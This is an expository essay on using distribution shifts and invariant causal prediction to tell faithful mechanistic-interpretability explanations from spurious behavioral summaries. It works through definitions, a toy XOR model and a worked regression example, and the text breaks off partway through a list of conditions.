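# Using distribution shift to separate faithful explanations from spurious behavioral summaries

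## What counts as a faithful explanation, a behavioral summary and a distribution shift

A neural network computes its output through successive layers of arithmetic, using numerical weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these weights by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large body of data, so a network can work very well while its builders have little idea how. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that its developers do not understand how its language models (programs that predict and produce text) do most of what they do. The field of interpretability tries to explain how networks work, and its explanations range from a one-line label for a single unit of a network to a diagram of a whole computation.

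Researchers often check an explanation by comparing its predictions with what the model does on a set of inputs, but several explanations can pass this check. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical chest X-ray model whose pneumonia predictions supposedly rely on a unit that detects lung opacity. The unit actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. If the opacity and the marking occur together in every available image, both explanations fit the data equally well, but only the marking explanation describes what the model does. One proposed way to tell such explanations apart is to change the mix of inputs and see which explanation stays accurate. Whether this works depends on what "faithful", "accurate" and "change" mean, and researchers use all three terms loosely.

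### Faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They acknowledge that this leaves open what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a more exact definition, under which an explanation is faithful to a model over a data distribution to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match those the model computes. In plainer words, the parts and steps a faithful explanation describes correspond to those the model uses to produce its output, within a stated scope, which is the set of inputs for which the explanation's author claims it holds.

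A claim that an explanation is faithful is incomplete unless it states the explanation's scope and precision. Explanations simplify, so they lose information, and Jacovi and Goldberg infer that an explanation will deviate from the model on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and in which region of the input space. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that anyone interpreting a network does so at some chosen scale of precision.

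Faithfulness is also easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The more convincing highlights would steer users toward the correct answers and improve their performance, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model decided. For this reason, they want human judgment kept out of faithfulness tests. People also can't judge whether an explanation is faithful unless they already understand the model.

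A faithful explanation also doesn't have to justify the answer. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns against confusing faithfulness with giving a correct argument for solving the task. If a model outputs 41 for 17 × 3, a faithful explanation shows how it got 41, and a correct derivation of 51 would be unfaithful.

That leaves agreement, the confusion that matters most for shift tests. Agreement is the share of inputs from a given distribution on which an explanation's prediction matches the model's output, right or wrong. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, $E(x)$ for the explanation's prediction and $P$ for the distribution:

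$$A_P(E) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\left[E(x) = f(x)\right]$$

If the explanation is itself a small program, anyone can directly compute how often its predictions match the model's outputs, a measure that Jacovi and Goldberg report the literature calls fidelity. For a text explanation, a person or a second model has to read it and guess what the model being explained will do.

An explanation can agree closely with a model's outputs and still be unfaithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate "behavioural" faithfulness (same outputs) from "explanatory" faithfulness (same internal steps) and hold that matching outputs is not enough if the algorithms differ. For example, two programs can sort every list into the same order by different procedures. Explanations that predict the same output on every possible input but describe different internal steps are input-equivalent, and no choice of inputs can separate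 them by their predictions. Much of the literature nevertheless assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind existing tests but do not endorse it.

### Behavioral summaries

A behavioral summary is a description that matches a model's outputs on some inputs but either makes no claim about how the model computes them or gets this wrong. It is spurious if it matches them only because of a correlation in the data it was based on.

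The clearest example of a behavioral summary is a surrogate model. Suppose someone runs thousands of loan applications through a lender's network, records its decisions and fits a small decision tree to them. The tree may agree with the network on almost every application. But it is fitted without using any information about the network's internals, so a branch on "postcode" shows only that postcodes help predict the network's decisions on those applications.

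Labels for single units, or neurons, are a less obvious case because they concern something inside the model. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 labeled all 307,200 neurons of an older language model, GPT-2. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the researchers ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts, and GPT-4 based each label on the 20 that activated the neuron most. Just over 1,000 neurons received labels scoring at least 0.8, which OpenAI takes to mean that the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior. Even a high score doesn't cover what the neuron does when it is weakly active or on texts unlike those 50,000. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) later proposed guidelines for writing interpretations that stay valid over a broader set of activating contexts.

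Some accounts of a model's habits are verbal, such as "it refuses whenever a request mentions weapons", and sometimes the model writes them itself. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of their own answers favor plausibility over faithfulness, partly because of how developers train them. In a newer technique, the natural-language autoencoder, one network describes a model's internal state in words and another rebuilds the state from the description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason for caution about treating a good reconstruction as strong evidence for the description. Over 40 conversations, the true account of a state beat accounts of other states in all 320 comparisons. But against equally fluent versions with one, two or four of its claims made false, it won only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing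 would give 50%. So a description can identify the right state even when it contains a false claim that the comparison barely detects. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) therefore requires that any check on an explanation be able to refute it.

Philosophers of science drew a similar line earlier. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver contrasts explanations with "phenomenal" models, which reproduce a system's inputs and outputs without showing how it works. Ptolemy's epicycles predict where the planets will appear, and Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, but neither explains why. Craver also argues that describing a possible mechanism is not enough, because the system may work differently. Two sticks with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, for example, but most people do not multiply that way. Kaplan and Craver (2011),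 in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this into a requirement that elements of an explanatory model map onto elements of the mechanism.

Critics think the requirement is too strict. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that one explanation from neuroscience does not fit it. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, soften it somewhat. They say the ideal gas law does explain why a balloon popped under a hair dryer, though it cannot explain why gases obey the law. By the same reasoning, "it refused because the prompt mentioned weapons" could be a true causal claim about an input and still leave the network's internal workings unexplained. The dispute is largely about which descriptions count as explanations. A claim of faithfulness, as defined above, needs the mapping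 whichever side is right.

Craver also suggests, in a remark directly relevant to shift tests, that working only in a narrow range of conditions is one sign of a mere model. He then corrects himself, writing that adequacy to the phenomena and explanatory force "can and do vary independently of one another".

### The parts of a network that explanations mention

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The lists between the network's input and output are called hidden activations, and a neuron's activity is one entry in such a list. Researchers use "feature" to mean a pattern across many entries that may represent something recognizable, such as a language or a tone of voice.

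A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's hidden activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the model's behavior.

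A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites hidden activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, then reconstructs the activations from those features. The features are often easier to interpret than neurons. But Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a small reconstruction error does not establish that no other set of features would work.

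A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher proposes as the part carrying out a behavior. The usual search scores each connection by its effect on the output and keeps those with the highest scores. Ablation means disabling a component, for instance by overwriting its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. It is a form of intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value instead of letting it arise as usual. If the output changes, the component matters, at least under that manipulation. The size of the change can be misleading, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss, as Hu and colleagues note. Probes and ablations therefore address different questions, and Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question make the difference precise.

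Papers about these objects use the word "faithfulness" for several different quantities, so a high score is hard to interpret without knowing which one it reports. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, follow the common usage for circuits. They switch the input from a "corrupted" version to a clean one, measure how far the output moves when only the circuit can respond, and divide by how far it moves in the full model. A perfect score is 1. This method compares behavior, though it involves intervening in the network, and it doesn't establish whether a researcher's account of what each part of the circuit does is right. Yan and colleagues use the word for the similarity between a neuron's activity and a concept over a data distribution, which is close to agreement. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), it means that each claim in a text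 is true of the activation, and the paper expressly excludes the model's downstream computation.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a change in how likely each input is, while the model's weights stay fixed. An environment is one of the distributions from which a researcher draws inputs for a comparison.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles and colleagues, 2021) separates three kinds of shift, which *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with colored shapes. In the first kind, frequencies change. For example, red shapes are rare in the original data and common later. In the second, a correlation breaks. At first every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, and later any shape can be any color. In the third, something new appears, such as blue shapes when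 the original data contained none. Wiles and colleagues treat unseen values as an extreme case of the first kind, with a starting frequency of zero. Real data often mixes the kinds. In a collection of wildlife photographs that Jeon and colleagues use, the later images come from different cameras and contain the animals in different proportions.

Agreement between an explanation and a model can change substantially even when only the frequencies of inputs change. Suppose an explanation matches the model on 99% of ordinary inputs and 40% of unusual ones. Overall agreement is about 96% if unusual inputs make up 5% of the data, but about 70% if they make up half. The model and the explanation are the same in both cases, and every input is of a familiar kind.

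Both papers compare a model's training data with its test data. For an explanation, the relevant comparison is between the data used to build it and the data used to test it. For example, a language model may have trained on a lot of legal text, while the examples used to label one of its neurons contain hardly any. Testing the label on legal text is then a distribution shift for the label, even though the model trained on such text.

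### Two senses of stability

"Stable under shift" can mean two things. An explanation has predictive stability if, left unchanged, it still agrees with the model when the distribution changes. It has re-derivation stability if rerunning the explanation method on the shifted data returns the same explanation. Suppose a researcher uses general web text to label a neuron "cooking words", then tests the label on chemistry papers. To test predictive stability, the researcher keeps the label and checks whether it still predicts when the neuron is active. To test re-derivation stability, the researcher reruns the labeling procedure on the chemistry papers and checks whether it returns "cooking words" again. If the neuron does track cooking words, the old label will correctly predict that the neuron is rarely active on chemistry papers, but the rerun may well return a different label because its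 examples contain no cooking.

The opposite mismatch is also possible, since a method that always returned the same answer would have perfect re-derivation stability but carry no information about the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites the known result that some explanation methods give the same output even after researchers randomize the model's weights. The proposal to use shifted inputs to separate faithful explanations from spurious summaries concerns predictive stability.

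Re-derivation often fails in practice. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reran circuit searches on altered data and measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. Mean overlap was 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts but 0.561 when they only resampled the original data, so much of the instability there may be sampling noise. Wording may also matter. Wu and colleagues found that circuits for individual prompts on a grammar task in GPT-2 fell into two groups according to the prompts' wording, with almost no overlap between the groups. This is hard to compare with the higher overlap under paraphrasing, since Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the grammar task. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits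 for different wordings. If so, a search can correctly return different circuits for different prompts, and the change is weak evidence against the first circuit on the prompts it was meant to explain.

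## The argument from stability to faithfulness

The argument for using shifted inputs to find faithful explanations has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A faithful explanation keeps its agreement with the model when the input distribution shifts.
2. An unfaithful explanation loses agreement under at least one of the shifts in the test.
3. So the explanations that keep their agreement under every shift in the test are the faithful ones.

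To make "keeps its agreement" exact, let $P$ be the distribution of the audit data, on which researchers first checked the explanation, and let $Q_1, \dots, Q_k$ be the shifted distributions in the test. An explanation $E$ passes if

$$A_{Q_i}(E) \ge A_P(E) - \delta \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest drop that the tester will put down to noise.

The argument is valid, because if both premises are true, the explanations that pass the test are exactly the faithful ones. But either premise could be true without the other. Premise 1 lets a tester conclude that an explanation that fails is unfaithful, and premise 2 lets a tester conclude that one that passes is faithful.

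Premise 1 is trivially true if $E(x) = f(x)$ for every input in the explanation's scope, because agreement is then 100% under every distribution over that scope. Most explanations make some errors, though, so premise 1 requires that these errors not be concentrated among the inputs that the shift makes more common. It also requires that the shifted inputs lie within the explanation's scope, and that someone can work out what the explanation predicts for unfamiliar inputs.

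Premise 2 assumes that every unfaithful explanation makes a wrong prediction on some possible input. This is false whenever an unfaithful explanation is input-equivalent to a faithful one. The premise also assumes that the test contains enough of the inputs that would expose the error. Choosing those inputs requires some idea of what the error might be.

Researchers already use versions of this argument. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) studies language models' explanations of their own answers. It starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs, which is close to premise 1. In its test, an observer sees the model's answer to a question, with or without the explanation, and predicts the answer to a slightly changed question. Treating better predictions as a sign of faithfulness also requires something like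 premise 2, because an explanation could help the observer while misdescribing how the model reached its answer.

### Invariance as a mark of structure

The idea that structural relations survive changes that break mere regularities has a long history in economics, where it was called "autonomy". A comment recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* attributes the original concept to Ragnar Frisch, who used it for a feature of the economy, such as a parameter, that stays the same when other things change. It also credits Tjalling Koopmans with a related sense, in which a relation is autonomous if an economist can move it from one model to another.

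The economist Trygve Haavelmo developed the idea in 1944 and illustrated it with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road might give a very accurate rule relating gas pedal pressure to top speed. The rule would be good enough for driving, but it wouldn't explain how the engine works, and it could fail as soon as any working part changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold after such a change. In Haavelmo's terms, a relation is more autonomous when it holds in a larger class of possible structures.

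Haavelmo's account suggests two limits on shift tests. First, Haavelmo distinguished autonomy, which concerns hypothetical changes, from observed persistence, which depends on the changes that actually occur. A relation with little autonomy can persist for a long time if nothing disturbs the conditions it depends on. A shift test measures persistence under the shifts the tester tries. Second, the pedal rule fails when a part of the car changes, but a distribution shift changes only the model's inputs, which is more like driving the car on a wet or hilly road. Changing a part corresponds to intervening inside the model, and much of the evidence that a relation is structural, in Haavelmo's sense, would have to come from such interventions.

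The philosopher James Woodward turned autonomy into a general account of explanation. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) credits Haavelmo and compares two systems of equations for the same four variables. In the first, the variables $X_3$ and $X_4$ influence each other, and each also has an outside cause. In the second, $X_3$ and $X_4$ depend only on the two outside causes. With suitable coefficients, both systems imply exactly the same statistical relations among the four variables, so passive observation cannot favor either. But only the first implies that intervening to set $X_3$ to a new value will change $X_4$. Woodward argues that among such equivalent systems, at most one will keep its form under interventions and let each coefficient change without altering the others.

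Stability under a change shows little by itself. Woodward (2000) points out in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that any generalization, however accidental, will hold under some changes in background conditions. "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket are dimes" stays true if Mars moves. But it fails under an intervention on the things it mentions, since putting a penny in the pocket won't turn the penny into a dime. Woodward therefore counts a generalization as invariant only if it holds under at least some interventions on its own variables.

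A barometer's reading, for example, is correlated with storms because air pressure affects both. This correlation persists through many background changes. To test whether the barometer causes storms, an experimenter could fix its needle at randomly chosen readings, and the correlation would disappear. For premise 2 to hold, a tester must similarly take the factors an explanation relies on and vary them separately from whatever they usually accompany.

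In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*, Cartwright complains that people often assume invariance is a mark of correct causal claims, or support the idea only loosely with examples. The paper proves a version for deterministic systems with linear equations. In these systems, a true equation is causally correct if and only if it stays true when its right-hand variables take new values, singly and in every combination. The proof needs several assumptions about how nature's causal laws fit together, including that quantities are related only where those laws make them so. It also assumes transitivity, which means that a causally correct equation stays correct when a cause is replaced with its own causes. A causally correct equation can therefore skip intermediate steps, so this kind of correctness is weaker than faithfulness about a model's internal steps.

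Statisticians have also found it easier to infer invariance from causes, which resembles premise 1, than to infer causes from invariance, which resembles premise 2. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces back to Haavelmo the result that an outcome's distribution given its direct causes is the same in every environment, provided that a change of environment neither acts directly on the outcome nor alters how the causes produce it. The proof is trivial, but the result doesn't establish whether other sets of variables are invariant too. Inferring causes from invariance is usually impossible without very many environments or special assumptions, so the method of invariant causal prediction draws cautious conclusions.

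Joshi and colleagues apply this tradition to interpretability. They criticize findings that do not generalize, and propose causal inference as the standard for deciding when a mapping from a model's activations to a stable higher-level structure is valid.

### A worked example

A toy model shows how both premises can fail. It takes three inputs, A, B and C, each 0 or 1. The XOR of two such values is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The model computes an internal value, $h = A \text{ XOR } B$, and then outputs $h \text{ XOR } B \text{ XOR } C$. The two XORs with B cancel, so the output always equals $A \text{ XOR } C$. The model uses B in both steps even though B never affects the output.

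In the audit data, A is a fair coin, B equals A 95% of the time, and C is independent of both and equals 1 in only 1% of cases. Three researchers propose explanations:

- **E1:** the model outputs B.
- **E2:** the model reads A and outputs it.
- **E3:** the model compares A with B, then compares the result with B.

E1 is a spurious summary that does well only because B usually matches A. E2 has the right input but the wrong steps. E3 has the right steps except that it leaves out C, so it is faithful if its scope is limited to inputs where C is 0.

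E1 is correct when B matches A and C is 0, or when B differs from A and C is 1. Its agreement on the audit data is therefore $0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.01 = 94.1\%$. E2 and E3 both predict A, so they are correct whenever C is 0, which is 99% of the time. The table shows how these figures change under two shifts and under an intervention that sets $h$ to 0 inside the model.

| Condition | E1 | E2 | E3 |
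|---|---|---|---|
| Audit data | 94.1% | 99% | 99% |
| B independent of A | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| C equals 1 half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Audit data, $h$ set to 0 | 99% | 94.1% | 99% |
| B independent of A, $h$ set to 0 | 99% | 50% | 99% |

Making B independent of A has the same effect as nailing the barometer needle at random readings, and it exposes E1. The audit data already contained cases where B and A differed, and E1 got nearly all of them wrong. But they were rare enough that a tester might have dismissed the errors as the ordinary imprecision of a simple explanation. The shift makes these cases ten times as common.

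Other shifts would not have revealed the problem. Suppose A equals 1 in 90% of cases instead of half, while B still matches it 95% of the time. E1 stays at 94.1%, just as the statement about dimes stays true when Mars moves. A tester who tried only this shift would see all three explanations pass.

The shift in C has the opposite effect, lowering every explanation to 50%, including E3. The model has not changed, and E3 describes its use of A and B as accurately as before. But the model now receives many inputs on which the step that E3 leaves out affects the output.

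No shift in A, B or C can separate E2 from E3, because both make the same prediction on all eight possible inputs. Setting $h$ to 0 does separate them. For example, when A is 1 and B and C are 0, the model normally outputs 1, as both explanations predict. With $h$ set to 0, it outputs 0, which follows from E3. Under E2, the model has no intermediate step $h$, so the output should still be 1.

This difference is small on the audit data, at 99% against 94.1%, because A and B usually match there, so $h$ is usually 0 even without the intervention. Combining the intervention with the shift in B widens the difference to 99% against 50%. The intervention can't replace the shift, because with $h$ set to 0 the model outputs $B \text{ XOR } C$, and E1, the worst of the three explanations, scores 99%. Only E3 does well both when B is independent of A and when $h$ is set to 0.

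### Four outcomes

The argument allows only two outcomes: faithful explanations pass and unfaithful ones fail. In the example, E3 is faithful and stays stable when B becomes independent of A, while E1 is spurious and unstable under the same shift. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a less artificial failure, in which a linear stand-in for a network trained on California housing data matched the network poorly on the lowest-income tenth of homes, which neither model had trained on.

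Contrary to premise 2, E2 is unfaithful but stays stable when B changes. It leaves out two steps that the model performs and that cancel each other. It is also easy to construct such an explanation from any correct account of a model by adding a step and then another that undoes it, which leaves the predictions the same on every input.

*SIFT* (2026) proves a general limit on tests that score the faithfulness of a language model's written reasoning using only the model's responses to a fixed family of interventions. If a mechanism with faithful reasoning and one whose reasoning plays no causal role give the same responses, the test must give them the same score, because it computes both scores from the same data. The same argument applies to a shift test whenever two explanations make the same predictions on every input in the test, even if they would differ on an input that the test left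 out.

Finally, E3 is faithful within its scope yet unstable when C changes. This may be common in practice, because explanation methods learn from limited data. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies dictionaries, or learned sets of features. When the inputs change to another language, for example, the model may rely on directions in its activations that the original dictionary doesn't capture. The dictionary's failure on the new language would then be only weak evidence that it misdescribed the model on the old one.

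Woodward would accept such an explanation inside its limits. An equation relating a plant's height to water and fertilizer can explain growth over a normal range, even though it fails when the plant is heated to 1,000°C, and even if nobody knows exactly where it stops working. But limiting an explanation's scope can also protect a bad one. E1 restricted to inputs where A equals B and C is 0 covers about 94% of the audit data, agrees with the model on all of those inputs, and cannot fail under any shift within that scope.

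The online post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a similar case, a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which causes the output. An account that credits the wrong input still meets the post's formal definition of a valid causal abstraction, meaning a simplified causal model whose responses to interventions match those of the original. The account's predictions go wrong only once the two inputs can differ. One commenter suggested adding to the account the condition that the inputs are equal. The poster replied that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the account a good explanation of the mechanism.

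Authors need to state an explanation's scope before the test. An explanation with a very narrow scope should get little credit for passing, because it makes few predictions that could turn out wrong.

### Why elimination is on firmer ground than confirmation

To reject an explanation, a tester needs inputs within its stated scope on which its predictions clearly differ from the model's behavior. The tester doesn't need a better explanation, a list of rivals, or much idea of how the model works. If E1's author claims that E1 holds wherever C is 0, the shift in B refutes that claim, regardless of what anyone later learns about $h$.

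A tester can still reject an explanation by mistake, but can check for the likely causes by looking at the inputs where it failed. When C equals 1 half the time, all of E3's errors occur where C is 1, which is outside its scope. When B is independent of A, 99% of E1's errors occur where C is 0, so E1 can't be defended on the grounds that it failed outside its scope. The tester can also draw more data to rule out noise and check whether someone misread what the explanation predicts. All of these checks concern one explanation and a particular set of inputs.

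To confirm that an explanation is faithful, a tester would have to show that every unfaithful rival would have failed, including those nobody has thought of. The tester can't show this from inputs and outputs alone, because input-equivalent explanations exist. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a parallel argument about scientific models of natural phenomena. Two models can match a phenomenon's outputs perfectly and each have a faithful explanation, although only one shares the phenomenon's structure. No rule that combines how well a model matches the outputs with how faithful its explanation is can pick out that model. Information about structure has to come from elsewhere, such as the choice of training data, constraints built into the model or independent theory.

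*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* says that a check must be able to refute the explanation. A shift test meets this requirement if the explanation's author cannot adjust the explanation after seeing the new inputs. But the paper also says that researchers should check some of an explanation's counterfactual predictions against the model's behavior under intervention. Shifted inputs alone do not provide this check for internal steps.

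Passing a shift test is still some evidence that an explanation is faithful, because the test rules out rivals that fail it. Suppose a researcher initially considers E1, E2 and E3 equally likely to describe the model's steps where C is 0. After the shift in B rules out E1, the probability of E3 rises from one third to one half. It stays at one half however many more shifted datasets the researcher collects, because E2 predicts each new output exactly as well as E3 does.

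## Invariant causal prediction and what invariance identifies

Premise 2 resembles inferring causes from stable prediction, which Bühlmann says statisticians took up only recently. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) showed how to do this with a known error rate. Its procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP), finds every set of variables whose relation to the outcome is stable and reports only the variables that all these sets share. The outcome can be anything measurable, including a trained model's output, though the examples here come from statistics and biology.

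### Structural causal models

ICP assumes that a structural causal model generates the data. This is a list of equations, one for each variable, that determine the variables' values. Madaleno, Sand and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction*, write the equation for a variable $X_d$ as

$$X_d := f_d(\mathrm{PA}(X_d), \varepsilon_d),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}(X_d)$ stands for the variable's direct causes, or parents, and $\varepsilon_d$ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other equations. The sign $:=$ works like assignment in a computer program, so the right side determines the left and not the other way round. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects turns the equations into a graph. The descendants of $Y$ are the variables that someone can reach from $Y$ by following the arrows.

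An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. Fixing a barometer's needle, for example, replaces only the equation for the reading. In ICP, each environment is a batch of data from the same model under its own interventions, or none. Researchers need to know which environment each data point came from, but not which variables the interventions changed.

### The procedure and its guarantee

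Suppose a researcher has an outcome $Y$ and $p$ candidate predictors. ICP has two steps:

1. For every set $S$ of predictors, including the empty set, test whether the distribution of $Y$ given $S$ is the same in all environments. Reject the set if the test finds a difference at significance level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
2. Report the predictors that belong to every set that passed.

If the relationships are linear and the noise is normally distributed, a set is invariant when regressing $Y$ on it gives the same coefficients and the same residual variance (the variance of the part of $Y$ that the regression doesn't explain) in every environment. The empty set is invariant when $Y$ itself has the same mean and variance in every environment.

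Let $S^*$ be the set of true direct causes and $\hat S$ the report. Peters and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr[\hat S \subseteq S^*] \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The proof is short. Since $S^*$ is invariant, the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. If $S^*$ passes, it is one of the sets that ICP intersects, so the set ICP reports contains only members of $S^*$. Errors in the tests of other sets don't affect this argument, so ICP needs no correction for multiple testing.

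The guarantee covers false inclusions only. A procedure that always reported nothing would satisfy it too.

It also depends on three assumptions. The environments must not act directly on $Y$ or change how its causes produce it. No unmeasured variable may influence both $Y$ and its causes, at least in the basic version of the method. The test's actual error rate must match its stated one. Researchers who sort existing data into environments must also avoid sorting by $Y$ or anything $Y$ affects.

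When either of the first two assumptions fails, ICP often still avoids reporting variables that have no effect on $Y$. Bühlmann considers both cases under a "faithfulness" condition, which roughly means that effects don't cancel exactly. If the environments act directly on $Y$, every set of variables fails the invariance test given enough data, and ICP reports nothing. If there are unmeasured common causes, ICP may report indirect causes of $Y$, but it still leaves out variables that have no effect on $Y$, with the same probability as before.

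### A chain of three variables

A small example shows how the report depends on the environments. In the chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, let

$$Y = X_1 + N, \qquad X_2 = Y + M,$$

where $N$ and $M$ are independent normal noise with mean zero. The variance of $X_1$ is $s$, the variance of $N$ is always 1, and the variance of $M$ is $t$. So $X_1$ is the only cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $Y$. The table gives the regression coefficients and the residual variance for each set of predictors in three environments.

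| Predictors of $Y$ | a: $s=1, t=1$ | b: $s=4, t=1$ | c: $s=1, t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance 2 | variance 5 | variance 2 |
| $X_1$ | 1; variance 1 | 1; variance 1 | 1; variance 1 |
| $X_2$ | 2/3; variance 2/3 | 5/6; variance 5/6 | 2/5; variance 6/5 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1/2 and 1/2; variance 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2; variance 1/2 | 3/4 and 1/4; variance 3/4 |

In general, the coefficient on $X_2$ alone is $(s+1)/(s+1+t)$. With both predictors, the coefficients are $t/(1+t)$ on $X_1$ and $1/(1+t)$ on $X_2$, so they depend on how noisy the copy is but not on $s$.

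Suppose we have enough data that the tests make no errors. With environments a and b, the sets $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ pass, so ICP reports $\{X_1\}$. With a and c, the empty set and $\{X_1\}$ pass, so ICP reports the empty set. With all three, only $\{X_1\}$ passes, and environments b and c alone would have been enough for this result.

The result for environments a and b is the most relevant to premise 2. A regression that uses $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, is perfectly stable across both environments and has half the residual variance of the regression on the true cause. Anyone selecting the most accurate stable predictor would pick it, but would be wrong to read it as a description of what produces $Y$. ICP avoids this mistake only because it keeps the variables common to both passing sets.

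### Why an empty report is a legitimate result

With a and c, ICP does not identify $X_1$ as a cause of $Y$. It is one, but another model produces exactly the same data. Let $Y$ be noise with variance 2, and let $X_1 = Y/2$ plus independent noise with variance 1/2. Then $X_1$ has variance 1 and the same correlation with $Y$ as before, while $X_2$ is generated as in the chain. In this model, $Y$ has no causes among the measured variables. No amount of data from a and c can show which model is right, so naming $X_1$ as a cause would be a guess.

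A report can be empty for other reasons. If a dataset contains a cause and an exact duplicate of it, each variable passes on its own, and the two sets have nothing in common. Every set can also fail, which suggests that an assumption is false. Bühlmann notes that this typically happens when researchers apply linear tests to strongly nonlinear data. A report is therefore more informative if it also lists the sets that passed. When Peters and colleagues analyzed gene data, they discarded any result for which no set fitted reasonably well.

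Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that ICP can identify, as long as the assumptions still hold. In linear models with normal noise, the procedure can find every direct cause of $Y$ if researchers intervene separately on each variable other than $Y$ and set it to something other than its usual mean. If all the other direct causes of $Y$ influence one of them, Peters and colleagues show that intervening on that one alone is enough to identify the whole set, except for special values of the coefficients.

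Those special values can matter. Suppose $Y = P + Q$ plus noise, and $Q = -P$ plus noise, so that the direct effect of $P$ on $Y$ cancels its effect through $Q$. If $P$ has the same distribution as the noise in $Q$, then setting either $P$ or $Q$ to zero doesn't change the distribution of $Y$. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test, and ICP identifies neither cause even though researchers have intervened on both.

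ICP's caution limits how much it finds in practice. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 settings with 1,000 datasets each. ICP kept its rate of false reports at about 5% or lower, while every rival method reached 40% or more in some settings. But ICP was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise. Bühlmann describes applying ICP to 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 measurements of ordinary yeast as one environment and 1,479 measurements of yeast with a deleted gene as the other. ICP found only eight significant effects, and held-out deletion experiments confirmed six of them.

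### Exactly which sets are invariant

ICP's guarantee concerns the intersection of the passing sets but doesn't describe the sets themselves. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, gives an exact description. Writing $\mathrm{DE}(Y)$ for the descendants of $Y$, the family of invariant sets is

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{inv}} = \{S : \mathrm{PA}(Y) \subseteq S \text{ and } S \cap \mathrm{DE}(Y) = \emptyset\}.$$

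In words, a set is invariant if and only if it contains all the direct causes of $Y$ and none of $Y$'s descendants. The direct causes are the smallest invariant set but rarely the only one, because an invariant set can also include variables that don't directly affect $Y$. If we add a coin toss $W$ to the chain, $\{X_1, W\}$ will pass in every possible collection of environments, because the regression gives $W$ a coefficient of zero. The same is true of a variable that affects $Y$ only through $X_1$. In Patel's simulations, sets that combined the true causes with an unrelated variable or an indirect cause passed 92% to 100% of the time.

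The description holds only if the environments don't interfere with the mechanism of $Y$ and also meet two further conditions, which can fail independently:

- **Descendant activation:** for every set that contains a descendant of $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given that set differs between at least two environments.
- **Parent activation:** for every set that omits a direct cause of $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given that set differs between at least two environments.

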